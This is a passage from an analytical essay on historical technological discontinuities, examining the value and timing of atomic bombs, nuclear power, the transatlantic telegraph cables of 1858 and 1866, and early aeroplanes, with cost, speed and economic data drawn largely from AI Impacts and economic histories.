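| Atomic bombs, average including development | 1946 | $111,000 |
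| Weapons in an American plan | 2013 | $400 |

The average is the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, about $20 billion, divided among the nine bombs that the United States had made by the end of its 1946 tests, at roughly 20,000 tons each. Another estimate of the project's cost, $26 billion, would raise the average to $144,000 a ton. Either average was bound to fall as the plants kept producing, so the cost of one more bomb is the fairer comparison. But that number comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot, just before the flight to Nagasaki, whether he knew what his bomb cost, and the pilot answered, "About $25 million." That is about $335 million in 2014 dollars, or $16,750 a ton for a 20,000-ton bomb.

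The price of TNT, 44 cents a pound, comes from congressional hearings. AI Impacts dates it to 1920 and seems to have adjusted it for inflation from that year, but the hearings took place in 1918. Consumer prices rose by about a third between 1918 and 1920, so the correct figure is closer to $14,000 a ton, not far below the atomic bomb's. The comparison also overstates the atomic bomb's relative cost, because the bomb's cost includes the casing and mechanism, while the TNT price covers only the explosive.

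Without a series of earlier prices, nobody can convert the change in price into years of progress. But the evidence rules out a jump like the one in explosive power per kilogram, which rose about 2,500-fold. Even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, the first atomic bombs made explosions at most modestly cheaper, and they may well have made them more expensive.

Nuclear explosions did become cheap later. The $400 figure is very rough. It comes from a plan to spend $60 billion on 3,000 weapons, some of them probably refurbished old ones, and it assumes a yield of 50,000 tons for each. It implies that the cost fell about 40-fold, but over nearly seventy years. American officials already considered nuclear weapons a bargain by 1950, but according to a Brookings study cited by AI Impacts, nobody ever validated that belief.

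### The damage one aircraft could do

A bomb's military value depends on the targets it destroys, and its energy is a poor guide to that destruction. *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey*, a government investigation of what bombing had achieved, estimated how many B-29s with conventional bombs would have matched each atomic raid. Hiroshima would have taken 220 aircraft carrying 2,100 tons of bombs, more than half of them incendiaries. Nagasaki would have taken only 125 aircraft carrying 1,200 tons, even though the bomb dropped there was the more powerful of the two.

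These estimates are based on a load of about 9.5 tons per bomber. Wilson (2007), in *The Winning Weapon?*, puts the usual load on flights to Japan at 8,000 to 10,000 pounds, or 4 to 5 tons. With that load, it would have taken 420 to 525 bombers to match Hiroshima and 240 to 300 to match Nagasaki. On either assumption, the damage that a single aircraft could do rose more than a hundredfold in one morning.

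The damage the United States could do to Japan changed much less, because the Americans already had plenty of bombers. According to Frank's *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, they had 1,002 B-29s in the Mariana Islands, within range of Japan, on 1 August 1945. Together, between a quarter and a half of those could have done as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb.

Conventional bombing had already caused destruction comparable to that of the atomic bombs. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) attributed about 185,000 casualties, dead and injured, to the fire raid on Tokyo of 9 March 1945. That was 23% of Japan's civilian casualties from nine months of air attack, including the atomic bombings. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Five Myths About Nuclear Weapons* (2013), Wilson said that, of the 68 Japanese cities bombed by American aircraft, Tokyo had the most deaths and Hiroshima the second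 most. He also found that bombers had attacked 25 cities in the three weeks before Hiroshima. Eight of them suffered greater damage than Hiroshima, although none had as many casualties.

The Hiroshima bomb, at 16,000 tons of TNT, was six to eight times as powerful as a typical raid by 500 bombers, not three to four times as Wilson says. He writes that such a raid could deliver 4,000 to 5,000 tons, but 500 aircraft with the loads he gives would carry 2,000 to 2,500 tons. The error barely weakens his argument, because a single explosion wastes much of its force on the area directly beneath it, while thousands of small bombs spread theirs across a city. The Survey estimated that 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs would have done the same damage as the atomic bomb.

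This makes the first atomic bombs look even more expensive. If ordinary bombs cost about as much per ton as TNT, the 2,100 tons would have cost around $22 million in 2014 dollars, against $335 million for an atomic bomb. The calculation leaves out the fuel, aircraft and crews for hundreds of extra flights, some of which would have been lost. The atomic bomb therefore saved aircraft and airmen, but probably cost much more in munitions.

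### Whether the bombs ended the war

A weapon that costs too much and destroys no more than a large fire raid could still be very valuable if it makes the enemy surrender. Historians disagree about whether the atomic bombs did. The dates alone cannot settle the question, because the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria early on 9 August, three days after the bombing of Hiroshima and hours before that of Nagasaki. That night the emperor sided with the ministers who wanted to accept the Allies' terms if he could keep his throne.

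Japan's leaders already knew that they were losing, but they hoped to avoid unconditional surrender. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, was trying to get the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, to mediate. The army was preparing for a last battle, called Ketsu Go, in which it planned to kill enough invading Americans to make the United States offer better terms.

Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues that the Soviet attack mattered more than the bombs. On 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, Togo telegraphed his ambassador in Moscow to press for an answer about mediation, so the bomb had not changed his policy. The Supreme War Council did not meet until 9 August, after the Soviet attack. News of Nagasaki arrived during the meeting and, in Hasegawa's view, had no effect on the debate. He thinks the Soviet attack alone might have brought surrender before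 November, and that the bombs alone would not have. He accepts that Hiroshima made those who already wanted peace want it more.

The abstract of Wilson's *The Winning Weapon?* goes further and gives the bombing of Hiroshima virtually no role in the outcome. His main argument is that both of Japan's plans could still have worked after Hiroshima, but neither could after the Soviet Union attacked on 9 August. The Soviet Union could no longer mediate for Japan, and an army that had moved its best forces south to meet the Americans could not also fight a Soviet landing in the north. He also asks why the destruction of one more city should have persuaded Japan's leaders to surrender when the destruction of 66 others had not.

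Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give the bombs much more weight. In *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, Asada argues that the shock of the atomic bomb moved the emperor to end the war, and that the generals gave in only because of the emperor's decision. His evidence comes largely from Togo and Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser. Hasegawa distrusts Kido, who worked after the war to present the emperor as a peacemaker. Better evidence is scarce because, as Asada notes, the Japanese government systematically destroyed its records before the occupation began.

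Frank explains Japan's slow reaction to Hiroshima differently from Hasegawa. Japan had its own atomic bomb programme, so its officers knew how hard it was to make the fissile material. They doubted at first that the weapon was atomic, and then that the Americans could have many. The second bomb weakened that doubt. On the afternoon of 9 August, the army minister, Korechika Anami, told the cabinet that the United States had a hundred atomic bombs and could drop three a day.

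A large supply of such bombs would have ruined the army's plan, Ketsu Go, which depended on an American invasion. The Americans would not need to invade if they could destroy Japan from the air. Frank makes this argument against Wilson's claim that only the Soviet attack made the last battle impossible, and the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, told American interrogators much the same in December 1945. The army's leaders did not think the Soviet attack had made the plan impossible, and General Umezu, the army chief of staff, told the emperor so at the conference that night.

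Both sides use the diary of Umezu's deputy, Torashiro Kawabe. Hasegawa points out that Kawabe sounds much more startled on 9 August ("The Soviets have finally risen!") than on 7 August, when he was "seriously disturbed" by the reports from Hiroshima. Asada points out that he still resolved to fight on. He did so after both events, however, so the diary shows which one surprised him more but is weak evidence of which one ended the war.

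Frank does not claim that the atomic bombs alone made Japan surrender. The emperor attributed his decision to conventional and atomic bombing, his loss of faith in the army's plan, and the "domestic situation", by which he meant the danger of revolt. Hunger made that danger worse, since the American blockade had cut off imported food. The emperor explicitly mentioned the Soviet Union only twice, once in a message to the armed forces on 17 August. Frank thinks the Soviet attack mattered most in making commanders overseas obey the order to surrender, since they knew little about atomic bombs and had Soviet troops to fear.

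Frank argues that historians should trust evidence from the time over later memories. By that standard, Togo's telegram is strong evidence for Hasegawa, and Suzuki's answer to his interrogators is weaker evidence for Frank. On 12 August the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, made a remark that gives neither side much support. He told an aide that the bombs and the Soviet attack were, in a sense, "gifts from the gods", because they let the leaders quit the war without admitting to their troubles at home.

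Wilson's claim that the bomb played virtually no role is hard to reconcile with Anami's warning or the emperor's own words. It is equally hard to show that the bombs would have been enough without the Soviet attack and the blockade. The bombs probably helped bring about a surrender in August. If so, their military benefit began within days of the first use, but its size is unknown because it depends on how much longer the war would have lasted without them.

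### The arsenal behind the threat

The United States had fewer than a hundred atomic bombs in August 1945. The table gives the size of its stockpile at the end of each year and the combined explosive power of the weapons, from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. The last column gives a different series, from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Weapons | Combined power (thousand tons of TNT) | Gartner's count |
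|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 369 |

The official figures, which stayed secret until 1993, are probably the better guide because they come from the department responsible for making the weapons. By those figures, the arsenal that Anami described to the cabinet did not exist until 1949.

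Bomb production had to start again after the war. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) describes how General Groves, who still ran the programme in January 1946, stopped waiting for Congress to pass an atomic energy law and made his own long-term plans. He acted to keep essential scientists, finish the better reactors and close the less efficient ones, and a contractor was to resume making the bombs' non-nuclear parts. In early 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled.

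The first bombs were also laboratory devices that specialists put together by hand. According to Los Alamos Science (1983), a series of tests at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, in the spring of 1948 opened the way to mass-produced components and assembly lines. The tests also proved a new design that got 75% more explosive power from the same amount of nuclear material. The first mass-produced bomb, the Mark IV, went into production in March 1949.

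Planners could therefore rely on atomic bombs from about 1949, four years after the first test. The stockpile grew that year from 50 to 170, enough for the first time to attack all 68 Japanese cities bombed in 1945. The date 1948 is also defensible, because the number of weapons almost quadrupled that year, but most of them were still the older, hand-built kind. In 1946 or 1947, the United States could have destroyed only a few cities with atomic bombs before needing its ordinary bombers again.

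The growth was steep once it began. The number of weapons rose 23-fold between 1947 and 1950, and their combined explosive power rose 37-fold. Even so, the 1950 stockpile was less than 1% of the peak, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) puts at 31,255 warheads in 1967.

Later weapons were also far more powerful. *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the New Logic of Nuclear Deterrence*, a reply to Wilson in The National Interest, points out that thermonuclear weapons, which the United States first tested in 1952, are at least ten times as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb. A country with many of them can do things that no fleet of ordinary bombers could. The reply is persuasive about the later weapons, but it also implies that much of the military value people now associate with nuclear weapons came well after 1945. That value is hard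 to estimate, because supporters of nuclear weapons credit them with preventing a third world war, and nobody knows whether there would have been one without them.

### Electricity from reactors

Reactors were already making plutonium for weapons in 1945, but useful electricity took much longer.

The first demonstration of electric power from a reactor came in December 1951, nine years after Fermi's pile, when an experimental reactor in Idaho generated enough electricity to light four bulbs. A small Soviet station at Obninsk began supplying a grid in 1954. The first large stations were Calder Hall in Britain, which opened in 1956, and Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which started up at the end of 1957. Calder Hall also made plutonium for weapons, and the American government paid for most of Shippingport. Although people often call them the first commercial nuclear power stations, their operation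 could not establish that nuclear electricity was worth its cost to an ordinary power company.

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at 17.5% in 1996, according to the annual World Nuclear Industry Status Report, cited in pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). The peak came 54 years after the pile and 40 years after Calder Hall opened. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* gives a share of around 17% in the mid-1990s and 9% in 2025. These figures are fairly reliable, because the two sources agree even though the association represents the nuclear industry and the status report is much less favourable to the industry.

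Nuclear power's share of electricity has almost halved since 1996 because demand grew faster than nuclear output. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). The value of nuclear power therefore peaked in the 1990s if measured by share, but is still rising if measured by output. By either measure, it took decades to matter and never took over its market as electric motors did.

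Reactors and bombs differed in value mostly because their buyers wanted different things. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from coal, so a power company gains only if the reactor is cheaper, cleaner or more secure. Fission's enormous energy per kilogram saves fuel, but the company still has to pay for the reactor, the shielding and the turbines. The wartime government wanted a powerful bomb that an aircraft could carry, so energy per kilogram mattered most, and the government was willing to pay almost anything for it.

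### Where the value was abrupt

Korzekwa regards the atomic bomb as an exception because its first version was already useful. That holds by one measure, the damage a single aircraft could do, which jumped on the day the bomb was first used. The bombs probably also shortened the war, which would have added a second kind of value within days, though nobody can say how much. But the first bombs had no clear cost advantage, and the arsenal became dependable only in about 1949. Electricity from reactors followed the usual pattern, with a feeble first version and a long wait before it mattered.

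## The Atlantic telegraph: a failure in 1858 and a lasting service from 1866

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, like the first nuclear reactors, worked too poorly to be of much practical use. In August 1858 it took 16 hours to carry 98 words from Queen Victoria to President James Buchanan, and it failed within weeks. The next working cable opened in July 1866, and cotton prices were among its first messages. Transatlantic telegraphy became valuable eight years after it was first demonstrated, but almost as soon as a lasting cable was in place.

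### Five attempts in ten years

Telegraph lines had connected cities on land since the 1840s. Undersea lines were harder to build because saltwater gets into most insulation. Herger (2024), in *Currency speculation around the opening of the telegraph between London and Paris*, recounts that a cable laid under the English Channel in August 1850 broke within hours and a second one opened for business in November 1851. An Atlantic cable had to be about 80 times as long.

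The first attempt, in 1857, ended when the cable snapped. In 1858 two ships met in mid-ocean, joined the halves of a new cable and laid it as they steamed in opposite directions. This cable worked. New York celebrated with fireworks, which set fire to City Hall.

The 1858 cable worked only briefly, and accounts differ on how long. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, says the connection lasted three weeks and was too slow for commerce. Grace gives about a month, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives six weeks. One Boston newspaper asked whether it had all been a humbug. The cable was still a first demonstration, because it carried real messages between the continents.

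Grace attributes most of the eight-year wait that followed to a lack of support. In 1865 another cable broke after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles, and its backers had to form a new company before they could try again. The American businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts and kept raising money for them. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought the cable forward by years. But money alone would not have been enough in 1859, because another cable like the first would probably have been poor too.

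### Why signals spread out in a long cable

A telegraph operator sends a message as short pulses of current. On land, the wire hangs in the air, and the pulses arrive nearly as sharp as they left. A submarine cable is an insulated copper wire surrounded by seawater. The copper and the water hold opposite charges on either side of the insulation, so the cable stores electricity along its whole length.

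When the operator connects the battery, the current has to charge the near part of the cable before much of it reaches the rest. At the far end, the current rises slowly, and it fades slowly after the operator disconnects the battery. A sharp pulse therefore arrives as a long, weak one. If the next pulse follows too soon, the two merge and the receiving clerk cannot tell them apart.

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out in the 1850s how this spreading depends on the cable:

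spreading time ∝ r × c × L²

Here r is the electrical resistance of each mile, c is the charge that each mile stores per volt, and L is the length. The length is squared because a longer cable has both more resistance and more copper to charge. A cable 80 times as long as the one under the Channel, but otherwise the same, would spread each pulse over 6,400 times as much time.

A higher voltage makes each electrical pulse stronger but doesn't shorten it. The signals of 1858 were so weak that the operators had to confirm and repeat them. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), one engineer raised the voltage to fix this, which destroyed the insulation after only 400 messages.

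The 1866 cable had more insulation than the 1858 cable and almost three times as much copper per mile. The extra copper cut its resistance by nearly two thirds, but thicker copper also stores more charge, so the spreading time probably fell by a factor of only two or three. Operators used weak currents and read them with Thomson's sensitive instrument, in which a tiny mirror moved a spot of light along a scale.

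The cable company had planned on five words a minute, about 50 times the pace of the Queen's message. The extra copper explains only a small part of that difference, and most of it must have come from intact insulation and better operating methods. Buchanan's reply to the Queen supports this, because its 149 words took only 10 hours on the same bad cable, more than twice the pace of her message.

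### Two jumps of more than a thousand years

AI Impacts measured how fast a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, could cross the ocean. On this metric, the 1858 cable was a jump of 2,085 years and the 1866 cable a further 1,335. AI Impacts says it chose the message length "somewhat arbitrarily", and the result for the first cable depends on that choice. The table compares that cable, at the pace of the Queen's message, with a ship that took nine and a half days.

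| Length of message | Time by the 1858 cable | Cable compared with ship |
|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 4 hours | 56 times as fast |
| 98 words | 16 hours | 14 times as fast |
| 500 words | 3.4 days | 2.8 times as fast |
| 1,400 words | 9.5 days | equal |
| 5,000 words | 34 days | ship 3.6 times as fast |

Grace also puts the break-even point at about 1,400 words. At the pace of Buchanan's reply, it would have been about 3,400. The cable was therefore a jump of two thousand years for a short note but no progress for a long report. The second cable, at five words a minute, could carry about 68,000 words in nine and a half days, roughly one short book. This raised the break-even point considerably, but a ship's mail sacks still held far more.

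The 1866 jump equalled fewer years of progress at the past rate than the 1858 jump, but the gain in speed was much larger. The time for a 25-word message fell from four hours to about five minutes, and on Grace's chart the 1858 jump is barely visible beside the 1866 one. The number of years was probably lower because the 1858 cable had already raised the past rate of progress that AI Impacts measured the 1866 cable against.

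Requiring the message to cross an ocean also makes a jump more likely, as AI Impacts expected when it chose the metric. Telegraphs had been faster than any messenger on land for more than a decade, but they couldn't speed up transatlantic messages until a cable crossed the ocean. The R-7 missile shows the same threshold effect. Measuring messages between two English cities would have shown a jump in the 1840s and none in 1858 or 1866.

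The 1866 cable sped up commercial news much less than it sped up the ocean crossing itself. Steinwender found that the latest Liverpool prices known in New York were on average ten working days old before the cable and 1.3 days old afterwards, which is about eight times as fast. A message now crossed the ocean thousands of times as fast as a ship, but the news was still delayed partly because clerks at several stations along the route had to retransmit each message.

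### A smooth trend in bandwidth times distance

Engineers often rate a communication system by multiplying the information it carries per second by the distance it covers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of ten years or more in this product between 1840 and 2015. A double exponential, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time, fitted the trend best. Measured against an ordinary exponential, optical fibre would count as a jump of 27 years. The figures come from a published chart that leaves out small improvements, and AI Impacts warns that its page contains uncorrected errors, though it thinks the conclusion probably stands.

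The first Atlantic cable would not stand out on a metric that multiplies speed by distance. At five bits a letter, the Queen's message travelled at about 0.05 bits a second over 3,000 kilometres, a product of roughly 140 bit-kilometres per second. An operator sending 20 words a minute on an ordinary land line reaches the same product after 15 kilometres. Because the metric allows more speed to make up for less distance, it does not reflect that the 1858 cable crossed an ocean, which no land line could do.

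### What the cable did for the cotton trade

Steinwender's study gives the best evidence of what the lasting cable was worth. She chose cotton because it made up more than half of American exports and a third of British imports, and because newspapers in New York and Liverpool printed its price every day. Her data cover 604 working days, from a year before the cable opened to a year after, and include the price of the same grade of cotton in both cities, daily shipments, freight charges and the age of the latest foreign news. After so many failures, merchants could not have planned for the opening date, so the cable probably caused any sudden change at that point.

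Merchants who bought cotton in New York had to guess what it would sell for in Liverpool after the voyage. At the end of September 1865, the Liverpool price rose from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound within two days. The news reached New York only on 9 October. The New York price then jumped at once, and exporters shipped unusually large quantities, which they could have sent more than a week earlier if they had known.

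| Measure | Year before the cable | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool price minus New York price, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 | −35% |
| Variance of that gap | 3.36 | 0.25 | −93% |
| Daily exports from New York to Liverpool, bales | 460 | 632 | +37% |

The American Civil War had ended only three months before these figures begin, so a recovering cotton trade might have produced some of the change. Steinwender's best reply is that New York prices began to follow a different Liverpool price once the cable opened, which a general recovery would not explain. Before the cable, they followed the price that the latest ship had brought and did not respond to the previous day's price, which nobody in New York yet knew. Afterward, they followed the telegraphed price and no longer responded to the ten-day-old price brought by ship.

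She also used differences in delay caused by the weather, which made some ships faster than others, and by occasional breakdowns of the cable. Across the two years, each extra day of delay was associated with about 23% more variance in the price gap. The estimate fell to 15%, with a wide margin of error, once she allowed for a general difference between the two years, so this test supports her conclusion only weakly.

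The rise in exports is less certain than the fall in the price gap. The threat of war in Europe had stopped the trade for four weeks in May 1866, and without those weeks the estimated rise shrinks from 172 bales a day to about 130 and is no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for transport costs makes the estimate much larger.

To turn these changes into money, Steinwender estimated how much the two countries lost each day by shipping the wrong amount of cotton:

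loss ≥ (price gap after transport costs)² / (2 × (slope of demand + slope of supply))

The gap here is the price on arrival in Liverpool minus the price paid in New York. The loss depends on the square of this gap, so one day with a gap of four pence costs as much as sixteen days with a gap of one penny. Steadier prices therefore mattered more than a lower average gap, accounting for about three quarters of the gain. The yearly loss fell from about £838,000 to £109,000, a saving equal to about 8% of the value of the cotton exports. The range of 4 to 13% covers only the uncertainty in the two slopes, not doubt about the model itself.

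These gains arrived within a year, but others took longer. Merchants began to trade cotton futures (contracts for later delivery at a price fixed in advance) around 1868, and organised exchanges followed in the 1870s. Liverpool's cotton stocks also fell over several years, and the 8% does not include the resulting savings in storage costs.

### Shares and bonds

Financial markets responded as well. Hoag (2006), in *The Atlantic Telegraph Cable and Capital Market Information Flows*, studied the daily prices of New York and Erie Railroad common stock, which traded in both New York and London, and found some evidence that the information lag between the markets fell from ten days to none. The stock's price had differed between the two cities by 5 to 10% before the cable and by 2 to 3% afterwards, according to Fessenden (2018), in *The Great Telegraph Breakthrough of 1866*. In 1978 the economists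 Kenneth Garbade and William Silber had found a similar convergence for American government bonds.

Herger repeats Hoag's warning that the convergence could be a coincidence, since the Civil War was over and a London banking crisis of May 1866 was easing. The shorter lag is more convincing, because calmer markets could narrow the gap between two prices but would not by themselves make prices in one city respond to those in the other ten days sooner.

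Herger's own study of the Channel cable found much less. Before 1851, London speculators worked with Paris exchange rates that were at least a day old, yet he found no significant bias in their guesses about the current rate. A cable was probably worth much more where it replaced ten-day-old news.

### Who could afford a telegram

The opening tariff was £20 for 20 words, but Scientific American's *Cost to Message London Is “Exorbitant”*, a complaint from August 1866, reports that the cable's agent charged £24, or $120 in gold, for a message of that length. According to Cano's *Wiring the Atlantic*, even the £20 tariff was a third of a fisherman's yearly earnings in Newfoundland, where the cable came ashore.

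A cotton merchant could easily justify the price of a message. A bale weighed about 400 pounds, so a difference of one penny a pound on a hundred bales came to £167. Most merchants did not need to pay for a message, because one short telegram could inform a whole market through the cotton exchanges' newsrooms, where merchants could read telegraphed prices at no charge.

The cable therefore became valuable while hardly anyone used it directly. Wikipedia's *Atlantic Telegraph Company* gives the first day's revenue as £1,000, or about fifty 20-word messages at £1 a word. At five words a minute, the cable could have carried seven times as many. If economists dated its value by the share of people who sent telegrams, as Griliches dated hybrid corn by the share of land, they would date it decades too late. Cano notes that almost fifty years later, a word by cable still cost a farm worker one to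 six days' pay.

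## Aeroplanes: first flight in 1903, ocean crossing in 1919, airlines in the 1930s

The first lasting Atlantic telegraph cable carried commercial news as soon as it opened in 1866. An aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic non-stop in June 1919, but regular passenger service did not begin for another twenty years. Armies, however, had already bought tens of thousands of aeroplanes by 1919.

### From the first flight to the airlines

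| Event | Date | Years after the first flight |
|---|---|---|
| First powered flight | 1903 | 0 |
| First military purchase, by the US Army | 1909 | 6 |
| Mass production for the First World War | 1914–18 | 11–15 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | 16 |
| The DC-3 enters airline service | 1936 | 33 |
| Air passengers outnumber sea passengers on the Atlantic | 1957 or 1958 | 54 or 55 |

On 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights in North Carolina, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. Their Flyer had no practical use, and a gust of wind wrecked it the same day. Less than two years later, the brothers had a machine that could fly 24 miles. Some people date aviation from Alberto Santos-Dumont's public flights in Paris in 1906 instead, which would shorten every lag in the table by three years.

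The US Army ordered an aeroplane from the Wrights in 1908 and accepted it in August 1909 for $30,000. One aeroplane brought little military benefit, so 1914 is a better date for when aeroplanes began to provide value. In the first weeks of the war, French and British airmen saw German columns turning east of Paris, and Allied commanders used their reports to plan the counterattack on the Marne. Later, crews photographed trenches and told gunners where their shells were landing. The main armies had at most a few hundred aeroplanes each when the war began. By its end, Britain, France and Germany had each built roughly 50,000. These totals show how much governments were willing to pay for aeroplanes, but not how much aeroplanes affected the outcome of the war.

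Airlines began regular flights between London and Paris in 1919, but for years most airlines depended on subsidies or government mail contracts. The 21-seat Douglas DC-3 entered service with American Airlines in 1936. The airline's president, C. R. Smith, said it was the first aeroplane that could make money from passengers alone. Smith was not a neutral judge, because he had asked Douglas for the aircraft, and airlines still collected mail payments after 1936. Even by his account, the aeroplane became commercially valuable 22 years after its first large military use.

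Aeroplanes were useful to armies before they were useful to airlines, for fairly simple reasons. A scout only had to fly a few dozen miles past the front and return, and by the end of 1909 an aeroplane could already cover 146 miles without landing. Armies had no other good way to see far behind the enemy's lines, so they accepted costs and deaths that would have ruined an airline. Travellers already had trains and ships, so an airline had to offer a safe and regular service at a price they would pay, much as a nuclear power station had to compete with coal.

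The wait was even longer on the Atlantic. Pan American began scheduled passenger flights by aeroplane in 1939, and air passengers overtook sea passengers in 1957 or 1958, depending on the count. By then, aeroplanes had been several times as fast as liners for almost forty years. But the liner Mauretania, which held the speed record for ships in 1919, could carry 2,165 passengers, while the aeroplane that crossed that year carried two airmen and some mail. As late as 1952, the new liner United States set a speed record that no passenger liner has since beaten.

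The transport geographers Bowen and Rodrigue describe air travel between continents as "overwhelmingly dominant" today. They report that a Boeing 787 on Pacific routes carries a passenger about 39 kilometres per litre of fuel, compared with 23 for a late model of the 747. The commercial value of aeroplanes has therefore kept growing long after they became the main way to travel between continents.

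### Airspeed records

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers the official records from 1903 to 1976 and reports only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. In March 1956, a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, flew at 1,132 mph. The previous record, set seven months earlier, was 822 mph. Records had been rising by about 16 mph a year, so the gain of 310 mph would normally have taken about 19 years.

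The first jets barely changed the trend in speed records. The last official record before the Second World War was 469 mph, and the first one after it, set by a Gloster Meteor jet in November 1945, was 606 mph. Because that gain took six and a half years, the new record was only about three and a half years ahead of the earlier linear trend.

The speed record rose faster after 1956. AI Impacts gives an average of 129 mph a year up to 1965, but this seems to include the jump. The average from the Fairey's record onward was about 103 mph a year, still more than six times the old rate.

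The Fairey's flight was a jump in the official speed record, but not in the fastest speed anyone had flown. Official records exclude rocket aircraft dropped from bombers in flight, and one of these rocket aircraft had reached 1,650 mph in 1953.

### A jump of 351 years over the Atlantic

By contrast, the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped sharply in 1919. The liner Mauretania had set the previous record, 26 knots, in 1909. In June 1919, the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours in a Vickers Vimy, a wartime bomber its makers had modified for the attempt. AI Impacts' study of transatlantic passenger travel gives their speed as 106 knots (122 mph) and counts the flight as a jump of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

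On a linear trend, a jump of that size implies that liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year:

(106 − 26) / 0.22 − 10 ≈ 354 years

The jump is more certain than its exact size, which depends on the trend assumed for earlier progress. The liner record rose from 10 knots in 1843 to 26 in 1909. If that rise is treated as linear, at about 0.24 knots a year, the jump is about 320 years. If it is treated as exponential, at about 1.4% a year, the jump is only 87 years, just short of a large discontinuity.

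The exponential trend may be the better choice, because it comes closer to the liner record of 15.2 knots in 1875. Steady percentage growth between the two end points would put the record at 15.9 knots that year, while a straight line would put it at 17.8. On either trend, the jump was far larger than the 1956 jump in airspeed.

The Vimy broke the Atlantic record by a factor of four, but it wasn't an especially fast aeroplane. Its crossing was slower than the airspeed record of 127 mph that a French racer had set in 1913.

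AI Impacts found four more jumps on the Atlantic after 1919, each worth 19 to 25 years:

| Year | Aircraft | Speed in knots | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 |

Some of these jumps probably owe more to how often people tried for the record than to sudden advances in aircraft. When attempts are rare, several years of improvement can appear at once. Liner companies competed for the Blue Riband, the unofficial title for the fastest liner on the Atlantic, so new records came often and in small steps. Aeroplane crews seem to have cared less about Atlantic records. In 1979, for example, an aircraft built in 1965 made the fastest crossing yet by a subsonic airliner, and the captain's account suggests that the attempt was more or less improvised.

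Gaps in the data could have the same effect, and AI Impacts found no records for the fifteen years before Concorde. It estimates that Concorde would still have been a jump of around twenty years even if someone had matched the 1979 speed in 1965.

### Why range determined the date of the jump

Aeroplanes became faster gradually, but their speed was no use for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Range was hard to increase because an aeroplane has to lift the fuel for the rest of its journey, and early engines were weak and often broke down. The table gives the fastest speed and the longest non-stop flight recorded by the end of each year. Different aeroplanes usually held the two records.

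| Year | Airspeed record (mph) | Longest non-stop flight (miles) | Share of 1,600 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 38 | 24 | 2% |
| 1909 | 48 | 146 | 9% |
| 1910 | 68 | 363 | 23% |
| 1912 | 108 | 628 | 39% |
| 1914 | 135 | 1,181 | 74% |
| 1919 | 191 | 1,884 | 118% |

The fastest liner averaged 30 mph from 1909 until 1929, so aeroplanes were faster than ships for at least ten years before they affected the Atlantic record.

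Grace gives the example of the Wright Flyer, whose top speed was about 30 mph. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a discontinuity. She notes that even this comparison favours the Flyer, because it sets an aeroplane's top speed against a ship's average over a whole voyage. The jump in 1919 was large because aeroplane speeds had grown much faster than ship speeds in the sixteen years before aeroplanes could cross.

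The fundamental change, from floating to flying, came in 1903, and by 1919 this familiar kind of machine could carry enough fuel to cross the ocean. AI Impacts suggests that the 1919 jump supports a link between discontinuities and fundamental changes in technology, since flying was a new way to cross the ocean, but the jump came 16 years after the fundamental change.

### What an observer could have forecast in 1914

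Someone following these records in the summer of 1914 could have predicted the jump and roughly how large it would be.

The longest non-stop flight had grown from 146 miles in December 1909 to 1,181 miles in June 1914, doubling about every 18 months. If that had continued, aeroplanes would have reached 1,600 miles early in 1915 and, by the middle of that year, the 1,890 miles that Alcock and Brown later flew. A more cautious forecast, in which range grew by the same number of miles each year, would have put these dates in 1916 and 1917.

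The likely speed was also known, within limits. An aeroplane loaded with fuel flies more slowly than a racer, so the airspeed record was a poor guide. A better one was Karl Ingold's flight in Germany in February 1914, in which he covered 1,056 miles in 16 hours and 20 minutes, or about 65 mph. A crossing at that pace would have been more than twice as fast as the Mauretania. In knots, and with liners gaining 0.22 knots a year, a crossing in 1915 would have been a jump of about 130 years:

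(56 − 26) / 0.22 − 6 ≈ 130

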